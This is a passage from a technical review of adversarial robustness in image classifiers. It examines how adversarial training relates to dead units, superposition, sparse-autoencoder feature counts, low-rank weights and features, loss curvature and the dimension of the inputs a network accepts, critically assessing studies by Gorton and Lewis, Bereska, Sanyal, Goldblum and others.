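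Leavitt and Morcos also tested the reverse direction by training networks on PGD examples. More PGD steps during training produced more dead units in both ResNet-18 and ResNet-20, and the surviving units were more selective. This supports Shafahi and colleagues' finding on MNIST, in convolutional networks and without Gaussian noise. It seems to conflict with Bashivan and colleagues, who found no inactive units in ResNet-18 after PGD training. However, they looked only at the penultimate layer, while Leavitt and Morcos counted dead units throughout the network. Both results could hold if the dead units are mostly in earlier layers.

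## Adversarial training and the number of features a network represents

Counts of dead units and of principal components measure how many of a layer's dimensions the activations use, not how many features the network represents there. A feature here is a property of the input, such as stripes or a wheel, that the network encodes as a direction in the layer's activation space. It is different from an entry of the feature vector, which is the output of one unit. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, so adversarial training could remove features without leaving any dimension unused.

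### More features than dimensions

In a layer with $d$ units, at most $d$ directions can all be perpendicular. Superposition is the use of directions that aren't perpendicular, which lets the layer represent more than $d$ features. It works best when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because features that rarely occur together seldom interfere with one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this in small networks trained on artificial features that came in correlated pairs. When features were present on at least half the inputs, the networks behaved much like principal component analysis (PCA), keeping the strongest combinations and discarding the rest. As features became rarer, the networks moved to superposition.

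Suppose a layer of 20 units represents 100 features that vary independently and equally, with directions spread as evenly as possible. The covariance matrix has 20 equal eigenvalues, so the rank, participation ratio and effective rank are all 20, and the 95% PCA count is 19. If the layer loses 70 features and the directions of the other 30 are spread evenly, the covariance matrix still has 20 equal eigenvalues. They are smaller, but none of these measures changes.

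In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) ran into the same limit when they tried to use eigenvalues to identify features that always occur together. A covariance matrix of unit outputs can't have a higher rank than the number of units, however many features those units encode.

### How small overlaps add up

Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, so that the activation vector is $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. Projecting $h$ onto the direction of feature $j$ gives

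$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features that partly register as feature $j$. With 100 evenly spread directions in 20 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.2, positively or negatively.

Suppose feature $j$ is absent from an input and three other features are present at strength 0.5. The interference is at most $3\times0.5\times0.2=0.3$, and a ReLU with a bias of −0.3 removes it. An attacker can instead change all 99 other features by 0.05, each in the direction that raises the reading of feature $j$. These changes add $99\times0.05\times0.2=0.99$, far more than the 0.3 that the bias removes, so feature $j$ seems to be present.

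The whole perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.50. If the attacker changed only feature $j$, by the full 0.50, the reading would rise by 0.50, about half as much as when the attack also uses the overlaps. If each separate change is limited to 0.05, a direct attack raises the reading by only 0.05, while one that also uses the overlaps raises it by 1.04.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tested this account on an artificial classification task. Each input contains separate pieces of evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. One linear layer $W_e$ compresses the input to $m$ dimensions, and a second computes a logit for each class. Because the correct class can be calculated by adding up the evidence in the input, they could check whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the correct class.

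They prove that the perturbation of a given length that most favours class $t$ over class $s$ is

$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^\top(w_t-w_s),$$

where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the classes' rows in the second layer. In the trained networks, the direction in which an input is compressed is close to the row for its class. The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class and $w_t-w_s$. PGD found nearly the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions.

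This match is less informative than it looks, because PGD follows gradients and, in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits. The two should therefore agree with or without superposition. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached a similarity of only 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

Better evidence comes from varying how crowded the classes are. The table gives accuracy under attack.

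| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, and going from two classes to five with no crowding lowered accuracy by nearly seven points. But the fall from 98.7% to 11.1% seems too large for this added difficulty to be the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues also report that none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes. This is hard to reconcile with the 92.0% accuracy in the table, since their networks misclassified fewer than 5% of clean inputs. In another test, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then left the inputs for that class unchanged.

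They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The evidence that it isn't necessary comes from Su and colleagues, whose PGD attacks on collapsed networks succeeded every time even though the networks' class means were as far apart in angle as possible.

The arrangement of features also matters, and no count of dimensions can capture it. In an example adapted from Stevinson and colleagues, two networks each represent three classes in two dimensions. In both, class 1 points along $(1,0)$ and class 2 along $(0,1)$. Class 3 points along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ in the first network and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ in the second. If the classes vary independently with equal variance, the covariance eigenvalues are in the ratio 2 to 1 in both networks, so every measure based on the spectrum gives the same value for both.

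In the first network, an attack that turns class 1 into class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3, because $(1,1)$ is perpendicular to $(-1,1)$. In the second network, lowering the evidence for class 3 helps the attacker. For a pure example of class 1, the smallest perturbation that makes the logits of classes 1 and 2 equal has length 0.71 in the first network and 0.50 in the second.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether attacks transferred between networks of equal dimension. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks arranged their classes differently from one training run to the next, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the inputs fixed the order of the classes, 98% transferred.

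### Adversarial training with 100 features and 20 units

If superposition makes a network vulnerable, adversarial training might reduce it. *Toy Models of Superposition* includes a brief test of this. Its networks compress a list of feature strengths $x$ into a smaller hidden layer and then reconstruct it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. As features became sparser and the networks began to represent them in superposition, vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training lowered that number, but it eliminated superposition only when the norm of the perturbations reached 80% of the input's norm.

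Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, studied the question more fully with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks at different sparsity levels, with each feature present in 10% to 100% of inputs, then trained a second set adversarially. In the second set, half the loss came from clean inputs and half from inputs perturbed by a tenth of their norm. The attack added a little noise and took one gradient step to increase the reconstruction error.

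Gorton and Lewis measured superposition by the number of features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2/20$. A represented feature has a column of length about 1, so the squared norm roughly counts the features. (The paper's formula divides by 100, the number of input features, which doesn't fit this description.) At a given sparsity, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension and made the networks less vulnerable. They also compared one robust and one non-robust network in detail. The mean interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust network, where an attack activated many overlapping features at once.

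However, a squared norm isn't a true count because, as Bereska and colleagues point out, multiplying the weights by a constant changes it. Sixty columns of length 1 give three features per dimension, but if they all shrink to length 0.8, the figure falls to 1.9 even though the network hasn't lost any features. Shrinking every column by 30% would also halve the interference. Adversarial training could plausibly shrink the columns, since smaller weights pass on less of a perturbation.

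Vulnerability didn't track the number of features per dimension exactly. It dipped when features formed pairs that shared one dimension and pointed in opposite directions. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from this number. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features leave a network less vulnerable than others at the same level of superposition.

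### Which features the toy model drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of network but counted a feature as dropped if its column was shorter than 0.01. This test distinguishes dropping some features from moderately shrinking all of them. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard ones, even when all 100 features had the same distribution. Elimadi tested this at only four sparsity levels, from 0.78 to 0.90, chosen because the effect appears there. Both kinds of network drop most features at sparsities of 0.7 and below and keep all of them at 0.98 and above.

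Elimadi proposes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which are informative on clean inputs but easy for an attacker to disrupt. To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. At all four sparsity levels, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features.

The agreement is not striking given the size of the attack, which is a tenth of the average input norm. Elimadi draws each feature's strength uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets it to zero unless it exceeds the sparsity level. At a sparsity of 0.9, about three of the 30 robust features are therefore present in a typical input, each with a value near 5.7 after scaling. The average input norm is about 9.4, so the attack radius is 0.94. At a sparsity of 0.78, more features are present and the radius is 1.36.

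A non-robust feature cannot exceed 0.2. The attack radius is five to seven times that value and about twice the typical length of all 70 non-robust features taken together, so an attacker can erase every non-robust feature in a typical input using about half the budget.

Keeping these features also does little to reduce the loss. The loss is the squared error, so the difference in scale gives a robust feature 900 times the weight of a non-robust one. The 70 non-robust features together make up 0.26% of the squared signal.

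The design therefore nearly guarantees this result. However, the standard network kept all 100 features at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, so their small scale alone didn't make it drop any there. The experiment shows that a network stops representing signals that are much smaller than the attacks it trains on. The same may not happen in an image classifier, where a faint pattern can be highly informative about the class. A more demanding test would give the features a range of scales on both sides of the attack radius and divide each feature's error by its squared scale. If the explanation is right, the cut-off between kept and dropped features should move with the radius.

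Elimadi also argues that the dropped features interfere more with the others, so keeping them would harm the network. This evidence is weaker because Elimadi scaled the columns to equal length before measuring interference. A dropped feature's column is less than 0.01 long before scaling, so its direction may be mostly left over from training.

After losing 70 features, the network still represents 30 features in 20 dimensions, so it still requires superposition, and its activations can still fill every dimension. Even in a wider layer without superposition, a PCA count would probably not have detected the loss, because the 70 features would account for only about 0.26% of the variance, which is well within the 1% that a 99% threshold leaves out.

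### Sparse autoencoders on real networks

In a real network, nobody knows in advance what the features are. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $h$ from a longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z.$$

Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum of a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which researchers interpret as feature directions. There can be more columns than units, so the method can find features in superposition. A variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

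Gorton and Lewis trained TopK autoencoders, with $k$ set to 8, 16 or 32, on the activations of four ImageNet ResNet-18s. One network had standard training, and the other three were adversarially trained with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1, 3 or 5. At each value of $k$, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations first, so a simple difference in scale doesn't explain this. They take the lower error as a sign of less superposition, reasoning that activations are harder to reconstruct when they contain more features and those features overlap more. They say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

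Reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition, since it also depends on how many features are active at once and how evenly the signal is divided among them. Suppose a layer of 512 units represents 512 perpendicular features, so there is no superposition. If 64 equally strong features are present on each image, an autoencoder limited to 32 nonzero entries per image loses about half the signal. If adversarial training reduces the number present to 32, the error can fall to zero even though superposition hasn't changed. Such a reduction is plausible because robust networks respond less to fine detail.

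Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder entries that were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work through many overlapping features. A single-step attack raised it only to 128. PGD may also have raised the count because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations needs more entries to describe unusual ones.

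The reconstruction error doesn't follow component counts either. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Huang and colleagues, synthetic images and diffusion-feature alignment both lowered the error, but synthetic images reduced the classification dimension while alignment tripled it.

### Networks that gain features

Bereska and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to estimate the number of features directly, and found that adversarial training can raise it. Let $p_i$ be entry $i$'s share of the total activation over all inputs. Their number of effective features is

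$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

$F$ is calculated with the formula for the effective rank, applied to autoencoder entries instead of singular values. Because there are more entries than units, $F$ can exceed the width of the layer. Dividing $F$ by the number of units gives a measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values taken from the weights in small networks with known features.

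They then trained networks of several kinds and widths with PGD, using two to ten classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten, it usually reduced the number, by as much as 60%. Increasing the width had the opposite effect to adding classes. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes.

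When a ResNet-18 underwent adversarial training on CIFAR-10, its early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the number in the last two stages grew as much as fourfold. The late-stage growth disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it lose features.

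By this rule, a ResNet-18 that has to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes should lose features, which agrees with Gorton and Lewis's interpretation. But the two studies measured different things. An autoencoder could reconstruct a network's activations more accurately even when the network represents more features overall, if fewer of them are present on each image.

The fourfold growth on CIFAR-10, like the rise from 12 to 143 principal components, may be partly due to a low baseline. A standard network near neural collapse has little within-class variation in its late layers, so an autoencoder needs few entries to describe them. Any such variation that adversarial training leaves gives the autoencoder more to describe, whether or not it helps with defence.

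The autoencoder's settings also affect the count. Bereska and colleagues used the same penalty, $\lambda=0.1$, for every network. Halving the activations quarters the squared error but only halves the penalty, so a fixed $\lambda$ suppresses more entries in a network with smaller activations unless the activations are rescaled first. Bereska and colleagues recommend using $F$ only for comparisons under identical settings, not as a literal number of features.

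### Fewer features or more room

A network can reduce superposition by dropping features or by spreading the same features over more dimensions. The toy models have 100 features and only 20 hidden units, which the features easily fill, so dropping features is the main option. A CIFAR-10 classifier has far more room to spread features out. In the standard ResNet-18 of Ramesh and colleagues, 12 components held 95% of the variance in a layer of 512 units.

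Suppose such a network represents 40 features in 12 dimensions, and adversarial training removes ten of them and gives each of the other 30 its own direction. If all directions have equal variance, the 95% PCA count rises from 12 to 29 while the number of features falls from 40 to 30. The PCA count can therefore rise after adversarial training even though the network has lost features, and it can stay the same when the loss is much larger, as in the 20-unit example.

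Counts of inactive units are also hard to convert into numbers of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* also trained networks with ten features and five ReLU units. When features were present on at least half the inputs, each unit represented a single feature, so dropping a feature would free a unit. When features were present on at most 4% of inputs, each feature used a different pair of units. Each unit therefore helped represent four features, and the network would have to drop all four to free that unit.

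The roughly 400 inactive units that Shafahi and colleagues found on MNIST could thus mean that the network lost 400 features, many more, or none, if the remaining 600 or so units took over what the inactive ones had represented. Features can also disappear while every unit stays active. On an artificial task, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that dropout makes the network store each feature redundantly across several units, which leaves room for fewer features.

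For a more direct comparison, they propose training one sparse autoencoder jointly on a standard network and an adversarially trained one, so that both share a list of features. Features active only in the standard network would be those that adversarial training removed. Including a label-smoothed network in the joint training would show whether label smoothing removes the same features.

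## Whether low dimension makes a network robust

Low dimension and robustness could both result from something else, such as smaller weights or a flatter loss, so knowing exactly which features adversarial training removes would not show that losing them makes a network robust. To find out whether low dimension causes robustness, an experimenter has to change the dimension and keep everything else the same.

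It also matters which dimension is measured. Studies that link low dimension to robustness have measured the dimension of the features, the rank of the weight matrices, the number of parameter directions to which the loss is sensitive, and the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class. A network can score low on one of these measures and high on another.

Neither low-dimensional features nor low-rank weights guarantee robustness. Suppose images have 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and two classes differ only in the first value, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the rest are always 0. A classifier computes a single feature, $w^\top x$, and uses its sign to predict the class. With $w=(1,0,\dots,0)$, an attacker must change the first value by 1 to reach the decision boundary. With $w=(1,0.01,\dots,0.01)$, the feature is the same on every clean image,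 but an attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ shifts it by $\varepsilon(1+3071\times0.01)=31.7\varepsilon$, so a change of 0.032 is enough. Both classifiers have one feature dimension and weights of rank 1, yet the first withstands perturbations about 32 times as large. Trained networks might still tend to be more robust when their dimension is lower, but only experiments can show whether they are.

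### Low-rank weights after adversarial training

Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) studied the rank of weights in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, beginning with a theorem about linear classifiers that covers the example above. If the data lie in a subspace, projecting $w$ onto it removes only the part of $w$ that has no effect on the output for clean images, so clean predictions stay the same. An attacker who can change each input value by $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so the projection makes the classifier more robust if it lowers $\|w\|_1$.

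Low dimension doesn't always make a network robust. For example, with two input values, $w=(1,0)$ and data along a line at 22.5° to the first axis, projecting $w$ onto that line raises $\|w\|_1$ from 1 to 1.21. The theorem therefore also requires that the ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, called effective sparsity, doesn't rise.

For whole weight matrices, they measured

$$\bar r(W)=\frac{\|W\|_*}{\|W\|_F}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}},$$

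where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values and their sum $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm. They call this the effective rank, but it isn't Roy and Vetterli's measure. For $k$ equal singular values it gives $\sqrt k$, not $k$.

Langenberg and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 20 units on MNIST and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, then fine-tuned both on adversarial examples that changed each pixel by at most 0.05. In the MNIST network, the effective rank of some weight matrices fell, most clearly in the first layer. The effect was weaker in the convolutional network, where the rank of the second layer's filters fell only slightly.

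The network probably becomes harder to attack because its first layer ignores pixels that carry no information, and the lower rank is a side effect. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, which normally means a value of zero. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel it multiplies, so without weight decay, standard training leaves the weights on these pixels close to their random starting values. Adversarial training perturbs the edge pixels too, so their weights raise the loss and training shrinks them. Random weights have nearly full rank, so shrinking them lowers the rank of the matrix.

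Langenberg and colleagues also tried the reverse, penalising the nuclear norm and the absolute size of the weights during training on clean images. Attacks then succeeded much less often, though still more often than against adversarially trained networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the strongest nuclear-norm penalty lowered clean accuracy from 90.4% to 84.0%, while adversarial training with PGD lowered it to 86.4%.

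Penalising the nuclear norm is an intervention, but it changes more than rank. Halving every singular value halves the nuclear norm and leaves $\bar r$ unchanged, so the penalty also favours smaller weights, which pass on less of a perturbation. Langenberg and colleagues conclude that low rank and sparsity don't fully explain why adversarial training works.

### Sensitive directions in parameter space

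Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, report a strong correlation between robustness and a quantity called effective dimensionality, which describes a model's parameters rather than its features. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss with respect to the parameters. If the Hessian has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $z$ is a positive constant, then

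$$N_{\text{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}.$$

A direction adds nearly 1 to $N_{\text{eff}}$ if the curvature of the loss along it is much larger than $z$, and almost nothing if the loss is nearly flat. $N_{\text{eff}}$ therefore counts the directions in which small parameter changes noticeably affect the loss.

Khachaturov and Mullins measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were generally more robust when their effective dimensionality was lower. The main exceptions were ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets, and some VGG networks withstood PGD better at higher dimensionality. Model size may explain part of the trend, because larger models had lower effective dimensionality in most families of networks and also tended to be somewhat more robust.

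They then compared training methods on a ResNet-18 and two wide residual networks. Adversarial training nearly always lowered effective dimensionality, as did adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which, much like SAM, adds a small worst-case change to the weights during training. On average, AWP lowered it by 24.0% in the ResNet-18 and by 23.2% and 19.1% in the wide networks. AWP with extra training data lowered it by 29–31%. After they removed outliers, mainly poorly trained models, a linear fit on effective dimensionality accounted for at least 73% of the variation in relative robustness in each architecture ($R^2 \geq 0.73$). A ten-point drop in effective dimensionality corresponded to a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in relative robustness.

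Part of this relationship follows from the definition. Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1, and $z=1$. Then $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.5. Halving all three eigenvalues lowers it to 1.2, a fall of 19%, although the proportions of curvature in the three directions are unchanged. AWP is designed to flatten the loss, so it should lower $N_{\text{eff}}$ whether or not the model uses fewer directions. Robustness may therefore be correlated with flatness rather than low dimension.

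Dividing by clean accuracy also favours adversarially trained networks, because their clean accuracy is usually lower. A network with 45% accuracy under attack and 50% on clean images scores 0.90, while one with 60% and 90% scores 0.67.

Effective dimensionality and feature dimension can also move in opposite directions. This comparison included TRADES, which raised the PCA count from 12 to 143 in the ResNet-18 of Ramesh and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the loss can become flatter in parameter space while the features spread over more directions. Khachaturov and Mullins state that their findings do not establish causation.

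### The inputs a network accepts as one class

A classifier also assigns classes to images that no one would recognise, including noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class.

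They sampled it by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the probability of the class, stopping when that probability passed 0.9. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting images, which can be at most 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

| Set of images for one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 |
| Accepted by a standard network (0% robust accuracy) | about 3,060 |
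| Accepted by a network with 43% robust accuracy | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 on average |

Across 18 networks, the participation ratio fell with increasing robust accuracy, measured under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. Even the most robust networks accepted a set of inputs whose participation ratio was about 25 times that of natural images. In one of them, with 71% robust accuracy, the participation ratios for deer, dogs and horses were only 80, 133 and 140, and some of the samples for these classes looked like the right animal. Samples from higher-dimensional sets looked like noise.

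Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes vulnerability, because a set that fills most of the input space lies close to every image. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension $d$ placed at random in a $D$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The expected squared distance from a random point to its surface is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

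where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term falls by one sixth for each dimension the ellipsoid gains, since the gap in that direction disappears. In their simulation with $D=3072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but not its size. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared length of 3.0. At a squared distance of 50, the surface is about four times as far away as the attack can reach, so high dimension alone doesn't explain why such small perturbations succeed.

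The measured correlation could also arise because low robustness produces a high participation ratio. Uniform noise has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a small change makes a network accept noise as a cat, the finished samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly that value. A robust network requires larger changes, which can add structure that the samples share and so lower the ratio. In the strict sense, the accepted set has 3,072 dimensions for any classifier whose probabilities vary continuously, because a sufficiently small change to an accepted input never takes it below the threshold. The participation ratio instead describes how evenly the samples spread, which depends partly on the starting noise.

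The network with 43% robust accuracy shows that a large gain in robustness doesn't require a low-dimensional set of accepted inputs. For one class, its participation ratio was 3,016, almost the same as for the standard network.

None of this is evidence that low-dimensional features make a network robust. A linear map from 3,072 input values to nine features leaves at least 3,063 input directions that have no effect on any feature, so an image can change without limit along them and keep its class. Compressing the features can therefore enlarge the set of inputs that a network accepts as members of a class. Deep networks aren't linear, but the example fits what is known about standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, which can have about ten feature dimensions near neural collapse and still accept inputs that vary in thousands of dimensions.

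### Pushing features towards low rank

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, intervened on the features themselves. They trained ResNets on clean images with an added penalty that encourages the feature vectors $a_i$ of a chosen layer to lie near a low-dimensional subspace:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big\|W^\top(a_i+b)-(a_i+b)\big\|_2^2+\frac1n\sum_i\big|1-\|a_i\|_2\big|.$$

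$W$ is an auxiliary matrix with rank at most $r$, and $b$ is a learned shift. The first term is small only if a rank-$r$ matrix can reproduce the shifted features, as it can when they lie in at most $r$ dimensions. A network could also make this term small by shrinking its features to zero, so the second term keeps their length near 1. After each update, the method keeps only the $r$ largest singular values of $W$. The network does not use $W$ to make predictions, so $W$ can be discarded after training.

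They applied the penalty to the penultimate layer with $r=100$. In some ResNet-18s, they also applied it with $r=500$ before the last group of blocks, where the network has 16,384 activations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. For the transferred attacks, they generated the adversarial images using a network without the penalty.

| Network | White-box, 8/255 | Transferred, 8/255 | White-box, 20/255 | Transferred, 20/255 |
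|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 26.7% | – | 2.3% | – |
| ResNet-18, penalty on one layer | 31.3% | 60.8% | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-18, penalty on two layers | 37.6% | 62.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 31.0% | – | 4.5% | – |
| ResNet-50, penalty on one layer | 78.5% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 95.4%. The transferred attacks show that the ResNet-50's very high white-box result overstates its robustness. A white-box attacker could also use the transferred images, so the network's true robust accuracy at 20/255 is at most 20.6%. The white-box attack failed on most of the images where it could have succeeded, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

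The ResNet-18 results show this sign under DeepFool but not under PGD. DeepFool needed perturbations averaging 17% of an image's length to fool the network with one penalised layer on 99% of the images, compared with 1.6% for the standard network. Perturbations transferred from the standard network fooled the penalised network equally often at 4.7%. The apparent elevenfold gain in robustness is therefore at most threefold.

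The PGD attack also seems to have been weak. The standard ResNet-18 kept 40.9% accuracy after 7 steps and 26.7% after 20, so it would probably have lost more with further steps. Standard networks in other studies usually keep close to 0% accuracy at this limit.

Even if some of the gain is real, a lower penultimate dimension may not have caused it. Without the penalty, about ten components already captured most of the variance in that layer, so there was little left to remove. Penalising the earlier layer as well added six points at 8/255, and the penalty noticeably lowered the rank of that layer's activations. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's finding that robustness is associated with low dimension in early layers. But the penalty also fixes the length of the features, which can change the size of the logits and their gradients. Training a network with the length term alone would separate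 the two effects.

Sanyal and colleagues also built a network with an explicit bottleneck, a linear layer that can't pass on more than $r$ dimensions, in the same position as the penalty. This network was no more robust than the standard one and sometimes less so. To get half the images misclassified, an attacker needed about twice as much perturbation against the penalised network as against either of the other two. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training because every gradient has to pass back through a low-rank matrix, whereas the penalty only adds to the gradients.

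That may well be right, but it would mean that the benefit depends on how the rank is lowered and not just on how low it gets. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise found that a bottleneck didn't reproduce SAM's gain in accuracy. The test is weaker than it looks, though, because a bottleneck that allows 100 dimensions hardly constrains features that mostly use ten.

Sanyal and colleagues compared their penalty with methods that constrain the weights of a ResNet-50. At 8/255, accuracy was 43.8% with spectral normalisation, which limits each matrix's largest singular value, and 37.6% with a method that also lowers stable rank. Their penalised network reached 78.5%, and they conclude that reducing the dimension of features is much more effective than reducing that of weights. At 20/255, however, the two methods reached 18.1% and 18.4%, almost the same as the penalised network's 20.6% under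 the transferred attack, so most of its advantage at that limit disappears once gradient masking is taken into account.

### Forcing the rank of weights down or up

If low-rank weights made networks robust, raising the rank should make them easier to attack. Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda*, tested this by changing the rank of trained networks in both directions during 15 extra epochs. They lowered the rank by repeatedly setting each layer's small singular values to zero and retraining, and raised it by clipping the large singular values, which makes the values more equal. They measured the result with the same ratio, $\bar r$, as Langenberg and colleagues.

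The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18, with 20-step PGD as the attack. Adversarial training used seven PGD steps and a limit of 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.66% | 31.98% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Natural, rank raised | 93.66% | 22.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Natural, rank lowered | 94.44% | 31.53% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
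| Adversarial | 79.37% | 74.27% | 35.38% | 17.81% |
| Adversarial, rank raised | 80.00% | 74.92% | 35.55% | 16.80% |
| Adversarial, rank lowered | 78.34% | 73.19% | 33.68% | 16.64% |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network with high-rank weights was 1.9 points more robust at 8/255 than the one with low-rank weights. Almost all of this gap came from lowering the rank, since raising it gained only 0.2 points over ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, raising and lowering the rank each reduced robustness by about a point. Differences this small could come from chance, and the results include no error bars. Still, low rank gave no benefit in any of these comparisons, or in a ResNet-18 without skip connections, where lowering the rank reduced robustness by two points at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

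After natural training, raising the rank reduced robustness by ten points at a limit of 1/255, while lowering the rank made almost no difference. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that rank plays little or no role in practice. This fairly summarises the effect of lowering the rank, but the ten-point loss from raising it needs an explanation.

That loss is hard to interpret because clipping changes more than rank. A matrix with singular values 4, 1 and 1 has $\bar r=1.41$. Clipping them at 1 raises $\bar r$ to 1.73, but it also lowers the maximum factor by which the matrix can stretch a perturbation from 4 to 1. On its own, this should make the network harder to attack. Batch normalisation may undo the effect by rescaling the activations afterwards, and the extra training changes the weights again. Removing small singular values leaves the maximum stretch unchanged, so it isn't the reverse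 of clipping.

Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the claim that adversarial training produces low-rank weights, which they didn't find in their ResNets. Langenberg and colleagues computed the ratio on a matrix of each layer's reshaped filters, while Goldblum and colleagues computed the same ratio on the matrix of the full linear operation that the layer performs on an image. For a single filter that copies a 32 × 32 image unchanged, the reshaped filter has one row, so $\bar r=1$. The full operation has 1,024 equal singular values, so $\bar r=32$. The disagreement may partly come from this difference, as well as from the much smaller networks and easier datasets in the earlier work.

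The seemingly conflicting results of Sanyal and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues could both be correct. Sanyal and colleagues used a penalty that acts on features and doesn't limit the rank of any weight matrix in the finished network. Goldblum and colleagues changed the weights and measured only the weights, whose rank doesn't determine the dimension of the features. Sanyal and colleagues also trained only on clean images, while the high-rank advantage appeared only after adversarial training.

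The two studies disagree about how robust an ordinary network is. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard ResNet-18 had 0.00% accuracy in Goldblum and colleagues' study and 26.7% in Sanyal and colleagues' study. The difference is probably due to a weaker attack in Sanyal and colleagues' study, which makes its gains of five to eleven points hard to trust.

High-rank weights may help with other kinds of robustness. In *The Grokked Illusion*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that small transformers with a higher effective rank in their attention and feedforward weights forgot less of an arithmetic task when they were trained to memorise random new data. This too is a correlation, and it does not concern adversarial inputs.

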